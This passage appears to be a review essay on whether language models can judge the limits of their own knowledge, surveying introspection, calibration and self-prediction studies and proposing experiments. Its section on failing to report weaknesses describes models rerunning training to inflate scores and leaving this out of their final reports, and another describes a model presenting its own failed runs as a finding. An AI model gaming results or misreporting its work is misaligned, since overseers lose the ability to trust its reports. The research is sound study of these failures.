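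These results suggest that a network contains a little information about its factual knowledge that another model can't supply. However, the classifiers, rather than the models themselves, extracted it. Like the features that respond to familiar names, this information could guide a model's refusals without introspection, or have no effect on them.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach. Instead of comparing a model with an outsider, Lindsey changed something inside Anthropic's Claude models that nobody could have known about from reading the conversation. The experiment had four steps:

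1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, add the pattern to the model's activations.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

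A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written about bread might have guessed the injection from its own text. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they had not just made it more agreeable.

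Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept was affecting its words despite the denial.

In a different experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply and then asked Claude about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Its account of what it had meant therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text of the conversation.

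Lindsey cautions that the ability is highly unreliable, that its mechanism may be shallow and specialised, and that injection puts a model in a situation it never meets in ordinary use. Claude often described what the injected thought felt like, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details. The experiments also don't directly show that the model represents its own states, and Lindsey doesn't try to settle whether it has any subjective experience.

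### What the models detect

Other researchers have since found similar behaviour in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, even when the injection affected only an earlier part of the conversation. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in up to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither model reported an injection in 30 to 50 trials where there was none.

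The models were much worse at identifying the concept. Even in the best layers, they named it correctly only about 13% to 14% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in three-quarters of cases, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it, and then make up an answer.

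Some of the detections may not be real. In many layers, injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. In one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think part of the effect is genuine.

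*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection to a two-stage process in Gemma 3 27B. One set of features pushes the model to answer "no" by default. An injection activates other features, which suppress the first set and allow the model to answer "yes". This resembles the way Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises by default unless it recognises a name.

The base version of Gemma lacked this mechanism. It reported an injection about as often in trials without one (about 42%) as in trials with one. In another open model, the ability first appeared after developers trained it to favour the better of two responses. The subject of the responses hardly mattered, so the model can't just have copied the right answers from examples of injected thoughts. Post-training also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing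 requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which one the model has detected. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials. Even when asked to choose between an altered prompt and altered activations, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

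For Singh and colleagues, introspection in the strong sense requires both private information and a second-order process, which represents the model's own states as well as responding to them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large. The message would be accurate, but the program would be no more introspective than a smoke alarm. They claim only that the current evidence doesn't show that models can introspect.

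*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be a form of introspection. To count, the model's report has to depend on the internal change through a route inside the model, and it can't just be a direct translation of the change into an answer.

Detecting that something is wrong without identifying it might be enough for self-assessment, because a model can say "I don't know" without specifying what is missing. But the injection experiments tested whether models notice a concept that researchers have added. A model that can sometimes detect an added concept may not be able to detect that it has no facts about a charter.

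### Learning one's limits from other people

Lacking special access to their own states wouldn't by itself stop models from properly saying that a question is outside their area. People often learn their limits from exam results or their reputation, which their colleagues also know about. The people in Koriat's experiment with nonsense strings were still judging their own memory, even though an observer could have judged it about as well.

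Some philosophers, including Carruthers, think that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If so, people might also fail a test that requires special access to one's own mind. Singh and colleagues accept that models could more easily meet the weaker standard of learning about themselves through inference, and direct their criticism at the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect themselves.

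Level 3 doesn't require special access either. An internal state could track what a model knows and cause it to decline, even if a second model could predict every refusal. Similarly, the petrol in a tank moves the fuel gauge's needle even if a driver with a dipstick can measure the level just as accurately. Special access wouldn't establish level 4, because a system could have private information about itself without understanding what it says.

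Special access would be evidence against the version of the text-patterns view in which everything a model says about itself comes from what people have written about models. The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour is already evidence against that version, at least for short replies from a model trained to predict itself.

The source of a model's self-knowledge also affects how long its statements about itself stay true. Binder and colleagues consider a model that correctly says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If the model learned this from feedback on its own answers, they don't count the statement as introspection, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the feedback. The statement would still be a judgement about this model, based on good evidence. If the model had instead learned from articles that language models are bad at arithmetic, it would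 be relying on the record of earlier models, and it might go on saying it was bad at multiplication after it had improved.

People can remember their successes and failures, whereas models, as Xiao and colleagues point out, generally have no built-in record of how they have done. Xiao and colleagues supplied one by training a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on the right and wrong answers of eight models, including Llama3-70B. The Qwen model then separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones better than Llama's own confidence did, by 26.5 percentage points on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Developers could give a model its own results in the same way. If it learned that it had failed 80 of 100 questions about charters, it would have as good a reason as most people ever have to decline the next one.

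## How well models judge whole areas of their own ability

A physicist who says "That's outside my area" is usually predicting how they would do on a whole class of questions, most of which nobody has asked them. Similarly, a model that knew it had failed 80 of 100 questions about charters could decline the next one without reading it. Experiments on confidence mostly test a narrower ability, whether a model can tell which particular questions it will get right and which it will get wrong. A model can do this well and still badly misjudge its ability in a whole field.

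### Ranking questions and rating a field

Suppose a model answers 100 chemistry questions and states its confidence in each answer:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 85% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The model's confidence is useful for comparing chemistry questions, since it gets 70% right when it is more confident and 30% when it is less confident. But its confidence averages 90%, and it gets only half the questions right. If it judged chemistry as a whole by its average confidence, it would say that chemistry was well within its area.

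This mistake can lose the model money. If a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one costs $1, the model makes nothing by answering all 100 questions. If it learned that it overrates its chemistry and answered only when it was at least 90% confident, it would get 35 right and 15 wrong and make $20, without getting any better at telling which questions it is more likely to get right. A model that always states its average success rate is right about the field as a whole, but it can't choose which questions to answer.

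### Bidding for programming contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success before each attempt. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model's average estimate was higher than its actual success rate. Most models were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

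The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even, and one that judged every task correctly would make an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and its earlier attempts stayed in the conversation.

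By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits had risen. It had mainly become more cautious, like the chemistry model when its threshold was raised. Its stated chances of success had fallen only a little, and it was no better at picking out the tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but no model fully corrected its estimates. After failing about half the time, they all still put their average chance of success above 50%.

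Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, so most of the bad decisions came from bad estimates. By contrast, the decisions of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested mostly didn't reflect their stated confidence when penalties changed. The contracts may have been easier because the stakes were fixed and equal, so a model only had to judge whether it was more likely to succeed than fail.

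A third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which models had to fix problems in software over many steps and give a new estimate after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the size of the problem may have changed.

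### Self-descriptions that fit any model

More recent models did poorly on a broader test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Its nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking company policies and giving in to users who object to a correct answer.

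For each evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way in different situations, and asked the model to predict those rates. For example, they measured how often it abandoned correct answers in different exam subjects. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so it scored zero.

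When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. When they could see the exact test questions, it was 0.24. The researchers also showed them the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and these answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The average of what the other models said about themselves was a better predictor still, at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar call the self-descriptions generic because they describe AI assistants in general about as well as they describe the model that gave them.

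Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. Models working from a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on a test of ability.

That test, which covered exam subjects, comes closest to measuring whether a model can judge what is outside its area. The correlation was only 0.06 when models worked from a description, and 0.43 when they saw the questions. The average of other models' actual results predicted a model's strong and weak subjects much better, with a correlation of 0.83. Only about 4% of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to one model. The models could therefore have done well by knowing which subjects are hard for language models, without private information about themselves, but they either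 didn't know this or didn't use it.

This doesn't explain the generic answers on the tests of following company policies. Up to about 97% of the variation in those tests was specific to the model, so the models had plenty to describe, but their descriptions of themselves were still nearly useless.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why predicting a single reply may be easier than predicting a general tendency. The features of a reply are present in the network while it computes that reply, so researchers can train the model to report them, as Binder and colleagues did. A rate across many situations, such as the model's success rate in chemistry, isn't present in any single computation, whereas the model's confidence about one chemistry question is available when it reads the question. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

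The researchers also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before training.

### Failing to notice and failing to say

GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict on the headmaster's cricket shows that it can be hard to say where an area ends. Models answered questions about the headmaster's life remarkably well, using scattered information online, and GPT-5.6 Sol even found him in his school's cricket teams for 1869 and 1870. But the question was about the biographer's description, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no access to the biography.

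Users get the same misleading answer whether the model failed to detect that it lacked the text or had learned to hide this. But in the second case, the model has the information it needs to assess itself.

Models sometimes fail to report weaknesses they have identified. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new way to train models. Both struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their results. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was cheating, confusion or incoherence.

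Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, measured the gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. They tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on 64 computer tasks that nobody could complete properly, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84% of the tasks. It also stopped in the required way, gave the right reason and avoided making up a result in only 41%. In a separate run on the same tasks, changing only the software around the model raised the second figure from 45% to 94%. That would be hard to explain if the model had been unable to recognise the obstacles. However, it is easier for a model to notice that a task is impossible for everyone than to notice that the task is beyond its own ability.

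### Judging their own work

People can learn where they are weak by comparing their work with better work, but models may learn less this way. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models rated their own writing and judgements above those of other models, though real differences in quality may partly explain the ratings.

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. A poor graph doesn't show that a model has misjudged its own ability, since the model may just be bad at design.

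In a clearer case from the same tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but didn't let them write enough text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do.

### What counts as an area

A physicist's area is fairly easy to identify, since it is what they studied and work on. Collins would add that they acquired it by joining a group of specialists. A language model has no profession and has trained on text about nearly everything. If its area is whatever that text covered, it includes almost every subject, even medieval charters.

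If we instead define a model's area as whatever it does well, that area won't follow the boundaries between subjects. In 2023, Jacomy and Borra asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each request in 32 slightly different ways (*Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, 2024). GPT-4 gave the right date 54% of the time overall, and 91% of the time when all 32 answers about a person agreed. The models' answers tended to be more consistent for people who were looked up more often on Wikipedia. GPT-4 could therefore be reliable about one French person and unreliable about another, so neither "French history" nor "birth dates" would have described its area.

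For current models, the kind of task may matter more than the subject. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 produced basic charts so reliably that Epoch dropped that task from its tests, but it failed at designing a graphic in Epoch's style. It would therefore be wrong to describe charts as a whole as either within or outside its area.

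A model's area also changes when developers retrain it or give it a search engine, and the model usually has no record of past work that would reveal the change. "That's outside my area" is therefore often a poor answer from a chatbot, even when it should decline. In the case of the headmaster's biography, "I can't read that book" would have been more accurate and more useful.

### Too little feedback, or no understanding?

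People who think understanding is required could say they would expect these failures, because a model that fails half its contracts and still predicts success doesn't seem to grasp what failure means for it. But Blandfort and Pawar offer a simpler explanation, which is that nothing in pretraining or in training on people's preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Unlike students, who get their marks back, a model usually has its weights adjusted without being told how well it does at chemistry.

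Some models make poor use of the feedback they get, so a shortage of feedback in training is probably only part of the problem. Given feedback, Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved after only a few contracts, but GPT-4.1 got similar feedback and barely changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models learn from experience when they repeatedly play a complex board game.

Even so, models' poor use of feedback is weak evidence that the cause is a lack of understanding. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated too, and people understand what it means to be bad at something. They had no human results for their own tasks, but they cite a study of trivia and drawings in which models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which answers they would get right.

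If understanding is required, it is also hard to explain why the same model can rank tasks better than chance and still overrate itself on the whole set. A model with no grasp of what it means to be able to do something should do badly at both judgements. A supporter of the view could answer that the model was only reacting to how hard each task looked, not assessing itself. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after failing, which required it to use its own results. The supporter would have to credit it with some understanding or accept that a model can learn to decline more sensibly without any.

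## Experiments that would separate the two accounts

Researchers designed most existing experiments to answer other questions, so both sides can usually explain the results afterwards. In a better test, the two sides would predict different results beforehand.

The easiest version of the text-patterns view to test is phrase copying, in which a model admits ignorance only where people did after similar questions. The rival account is an internal monitor, a state that tracks what the model knows and causes it to decline (level 3). Four experiments could tell them apart:

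| Experiment | Phrase copying predicts | An internal monitor predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove admissions of ignorance and talk of expertise from the training text, then teach the model to abstain | It learns slowly, and declines only questions like the ones in its lessons | It learns from a few examples, and declines the right questions on new subjects too |
| 2. Teach the model an invented field, or erase a real one, without telling it | It declines as often as before | It declines less in the taught field and more in the erased one |
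| 3. Ask for unknown facts about familiar names, and for known facts in unfamiliar wording | It answers the first kind and declines the second | It declines the first kind and answers the second |
| 4. Ask the same questions in another language or format | It follows the habits of the new language or format | It changes its mind only where its ability to answer has changed |

The understanding-required view has no column of its own because its supporters disagree about whether a monitor would be enough.

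### Filtering the training text

Researchers could remove admissions of ignorance from a model's training text and then try to teach it to abstain. This should be hard if the model only copies such admissions, but easier if it has a monitor, because it would only need to learn words for a state it already has.

Filtering on this scale is possible but takes a lot of computing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed talk about AI from the training text of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They used lists of terms to flag 9.3% of the pretraining text and replaced it with other documents. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end Nvidia chips. In test scenarios about AI behaviour, the filtered model chose the action its developers wouldn't want 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on the unfiltered text. They then gave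 the models identical assistant training, which weakened the effects of the pretraining text but didn't remove them.

Admissions of ignorance would be harder to filter out, since they appear in novels, interviews and court transcripts, often without a standard phrase. Researchers would therefore have to compare how many training examples the filtered and unfiltered models need, not just whether the filtered one can learn at all.

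The closest study kept admissions of ignorance in the training text but did not teach the model when to make them. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on only Classical Chinese. They gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 in which a real person did something fictional, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. The model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts a text less well, averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the real people with fictional deeds.

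The model's words didn't reflect this difference. It expressed ignorance in 8.3% of its replies to questions on familiar subjects and in only 3.5% of its replies on unfamiliar ones. In classical texts, officials often say "This foolish minister does not know" out of courtesy before giving a detailed answer, and the model seems to have learned to do the same. The gap comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, so Chen and colleagues call it suggestive.

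This is good evidence that a model copies phrases when nobody has trained it to abstain. Chen and colleagues conclude that admitting ignorance requires explicit training, which is consistent with both accounts. They didn't try that training, so we don't know how easily it would have worked. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of missing knowledge, because text about a poet flying is improbable however much a model has learned about him.

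A version of the experiment that needs fewer resources may already be possible. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on artificial text, which other models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers made 20% of the factual questions lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because they expected that a model would otherwise answer everything. They have published the text, so someone could remove those examples, train a new model on the rest, and see how many examples of abstention it needs to learn to abstain.

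### Planting or erasing a field

Unlike steering, the second experiment changes what a model knows, while leaving the questions alone.

Park and colleagues came close when they taught a small model half of a set of fictional facts. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, where they taught real trivia to seven open models and asked each one, before and after, whether it could answer questions correctly. All seven got better at the trivia, but six got worse at judging which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5 3B's trivia accuracy, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Before the training, it rated its chances higher on a question it could answer than on one it couldn't about 74% of the time. Afterwards, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance.

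That counts against a monitor that updates automatically whenever a model learns something. However, training examples that always end in an answer might weaken the link between a monitor and the words "yes" and "no" while leaving the monitor intact. Training the judgement afterwards raised Qwen2.5 3B's figure to 79% and preserved nearly all of its new knowledge.

Fu and colleagues also found a way to make copying much harder. They saved versions of a model at several stages while it learned new facts, then trained one judgement component to work with all of them. The correct reply to the same prompt, "Can you answer this question correctly?", could be no for an early version and yes for a later one, so a fixed list of questions to decline can't get both right. They report that this training substantially improved the model's judgement of its updated knowledge.

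Researchers who plant facts in a model need to check that the model didn't already know them and that it learned them in training. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) tested prior knowledge by asking models 1,000 questions from each of two datasets before training, and they got about 4% to 6% right. A model can learn the facts without mistaking the documents for real ones. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B rated many of the documents as highly artificial but still adopted their claims after being trained on them.

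Erasing a field is harder because the knowledge may only be hidden. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering supposedly erased facts just by emphasising key words in the prompt. If a model answers questions about an "erased" field, its monitor may be working correctly because the model still has the knowledge.

Some methods of erasure also teach the model to refuse questions about the erased material, so its refusals are not evidence that it assessed its own knowledge. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studied models that process images and text, points out that a model can refuse in this way while still preferring the right answer. It therefore checked where the models ranked the right answer among the options. After erasure, the average rank in one model moved from 1.47 to 2.63, close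 to the 2.5 expected from random ranking. A test of self-assessment would need the same check and a method of erasure that does not teach the model to refuse.

### Separating names from facts

The third experiment breaks the usual link between familiar names and known facts.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, show how to write suitable questions. They took a template such as "Who wrote the novel …?" and completed it with either *Pride and Prejudice* or an invented title, *Starlight Reverie*. A steering pattern they found using such pairs affected a small model's refusals more than one found using unmatched sets of questions. This suggests that unmatched sets differ in ways unrelated to abstention.

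These pairs still change both the name in the question and whether the model knows the answer. To separate the two, researchers could keep the title *Pride and Prejudice* and ask who bound the first copies, which a model probably doesn't know. They could also ask who wrote "the 1813 book about five unmarried sisters in Hertfordshire", which omits the title but asks for a fact the model probably knows. They would have to check both guesses by having each model answer the questions.

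The nearest study, by Cheang and colleagues, covers only the familiar names. They found that refusal was harder to teach for mistaken associations than for guesses. They also found that the network's representation of the name was about as strong for mistaken associations as for correct answers, but up to 5% weaker for guesses. Both results are what we would expect if the model were detecting familiar names. But Cheang and colleagues didn't test known facts in unfamiliar wording, so their study doesn't show whether a model would wrongly decline those.

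### Changing the language or format

A language model can sometimes recall a fact in one language but not in another, whereas a person who knows nothing about charters can't answer questions about them in any language. Researchers therefore have to measure what the model can answer in each language. If it can give a date in Polish but not in English, a monitor should make it decline only in English.

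Chen and colleagues found that models trained on English web text expressed uncertainty in roughly 4% of replies, whether the subject was familiar or not, while Japanese models did so in less than 1%. But each language had its own models, trained on different text. The fourth experiment instead requires one model that speaks several languages and has learned to abstain in one of them.

Even a small change in a question's wording can affect the results. Brzezinka trained classifiers to recognise familiar names of one kind, such as athletes, and tested them on other kinds. They mostly worked, but did noticeably worse when the new names were cities. The questions about people began "Who is", while those about cities began "What is". When Brzezinka asked "What do you know about …?" for both cities and writers, classifiers trained on writers recognised famous cities almost perfectly, so part of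 the apparent difference in knowledge came from the wording. The models almost never declined to answer, so the study can't show whether the new wording would have affected their refusals.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers invent two fields, the bell-casting of Velm and the canal-building of Orrin. They write documents about both in the same style and assign the facts at random, so that a model can't work out one fact from another. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) used this approach for invented people, each with a name and six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer.

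The researchers then do the following:

1. Toss a coin to decide which field to teach. It comes up Velm.
2. Train the model on documents that contain Velm's facts, and on an equal number of lists and indexes that contain Orrin's names but none of its facts.
3. Teach the model to decline, using only real trivia.
4. Ask 200 questions about each field, first requiring an answer and then allowing the model to decline.

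The lists in step 2 make the names in both fields equally familiar. None of the documents mentions the model or what it knows.

When it has to answer, the model gets 160 of the Velm questions right (80%) and 10 of the Orrin questions (5%). The accounts predict these refusal rates:

| Account | Velm (taught) | Orrin (untaught) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase copying | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Perfect monitor | 20% | 95% | 75 points |
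| Imperfect monitor | 26% | 67% | 41 points |

With the imperfect monitor, the model declines 70% of the questions it would get wrong and 15% of those it would get right. For Velm, that is 28 of the 40 it would get wrong and 24 of the 160 it would get right, or 52 of 200 questions.

How large a gap should count? If the model really declined 40% of both sets, chance would produce a gap of more than about 10 points only once in 20 tests:

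1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.096

But a gap too big to be chance could still have nothing to do with knowledge. Perhaps canals sound more technical than bells, so a copying model declines 35% of Velm questions and 50% of Orrin questions. To check, the researchers train a second copy of the original model on Orrin's facts and Velm's names. The copying model would still decline more Orrin questions, so the untaught field's refusal rate minus the taught field's would change from +15 to −15 percentage points, averaging zero. A model with a monitor would decline more questions from the untaught field both times.

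The researchers might announce beforehand that an average gap of at least 20 points, in the right direction for both copies, will count as evidence for a monitor, a gap of less than 10 points as evidence against one, and anything in between as undecided. They would also need to confirm that the model declines a good share of the real trivia it can't answer, because a model that hardly ever declines will show no gap whichever account is correct.

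A large gap could still mean only that the model recognises Velm as a field it has studied. The refusals within Velm would help test this. With the imperfect monitor, the model declines 28 of the 40 questions it would get wrong. A model that recognised only the field, and declined the same 26% overall, would decline about 10 of those 40.

Researchers could also vary how often each fact appears. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) describes paraphrasing invented facts different numbers of times and training a model to say "I don't know" about the least repeated ones. To test for a monitor, researchers would skip the "I don't know" training and check whether the model still refused less often on facts that were repeated more.

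The closest existing result comes from *It's All Training*. Its largest model declined to describe 20% of subjects from the articles behind its training text and 67% of subjects from other articles. A model trained on web text declined only 7% of the second group, though it had probably seen many of them. But the researchers didn't assign articles to the two groups at random. Most of the first group came from a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, and the researchers chose the second group from outside that list. The largest model may therefore have learned to decline subjects that sounded minor or had unfamiliar names.

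### When training dictates the self-description

Developers often train models to describe themselves in set ways, which could ruin any of these experiments. A model that has learned to call itself an assistant with broad knowledge might say that both Velm and Orrin are within its area, even if it has a monitor that could tell them apart.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such descriptions through the training of small open models. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens in web text similar to what one model had trained on. In the sample conversations its developers used to turn it into an assistant, the phrase appeared about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion.

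The model's answers depended heavily on how Šekrst asked. The finished model denied being conscious 23 times out of 25. When Šekrst demanded a one-word answer with no hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious nine times. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious 19 times.

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) found similar shifts among 115 models. When asked to choose a writing task for its own enjoyment, GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations. When given a questionnaire about its experiences after completing the task, it denied having any in 85%. The study didn't test other kinds of report, so DeTure goes too far in arguing that a model trained to misdescribe itself in this way can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else about itself. A model with a scripted answer about consciousness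 might still decline trivia questions it can't answer.

The simplest precaution is to ask the model the 200 questions about canals without asking whether canals are its area. Researchers can also replace "I don't know" with a neutral reply, such as the number 5, which the models in Kumaran and colleagues' study gave when they declined to answer. Šekrst found that most of the trained self-description disappeared when the prompt lacked the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, so running the test with and without those markers would help show whether the model's replies are scripted.

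Another option is to test a model that has never read about chatbots. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* was trained on English text from before 1931 and has a modern counterpart for comparison. Its developers taught it to follow instructions using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. It can't have learned from articles that language models make things up, although the etiquette manuals may contain stock phrases for expressing modesty. The developers also used another language model to judge its replies, and that model could have passed on some modern habits.

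Researchers could also use self-descriptions in the test. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on different ideas of what they are, with 1,200 short dialogues for each. The researchers removed anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or an action, so that a model couldn't copy its later behaviour from the dialogues. In the invented example, similar dialogues could describe the model as a specialist in Orrin without mentioning what specialists decline. If the model then began answering questions about Orrin's canals, its earlier refusals would have depended at least partly on how it was described. If it kept declining them, its refusals would depend more on what it had learned.

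### What each side would have to commit to

No result can count against either view if that view is defined broadly enough. In its broadest sense, "pattern matching" includes any monitor that a model develops through training on text, so both a 41-point gap and no gap would fit it.

The text-patterns view is testable only if its supporters say in advance which patterns they mean. They could choose features anyone can find in the question without access to the model, such as its topic, style and names, and predict refusals from those alone. If refusals followed the taught field when the researchers swapped Velm and Orrin, this narrower version would be wrong. The broader version would survive, but its supporters would have conceded that the model has a monitor.

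Refusal rates cannot show whether a model understands if understanding means a conscious grasp or membership of a community. Collins could accept even the perfect monitor's 75-point gap without giving up the argument, and could fairly add that an invented field has no specialists to live among. A better test of Collins's argument would withhold a real field from the model, then teach it to one copy from documents and to another through conversations with specialists. Collins would have to predict beforehand how much better the second copy would be at judging its limits.

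Some critics have already made stronger claims than this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say models have no internal monitor for uncertainty, so they should expect no gap once researchers have matched the style and names. Broersen says that what chatbots know doesn't determine what they say about themselves, so secretly teaching a model about Velm shouldn't change its claims about whether it can answer questions on Velm. A large gap that reversed with the swap would count against both claims.

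Šekrst also says that a counterexample would be a model whose statements about itself stay the same however people ask, provided that training didn't produce this consistency. That condition is too broad, because everything a language model does results from training. It would be fairer to exclude only training on the statements being tested, as the worked example does by teaching abstention with real trivia alone.

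Someone who thinks that only a conscious speaker can properly say "that's outside my area" should accept that none of these experiments tests their view. But then they can't cite books that a chatbot made up as evidence for it, since they wouldn't have changed their mind if the chatbot had declined to list any.
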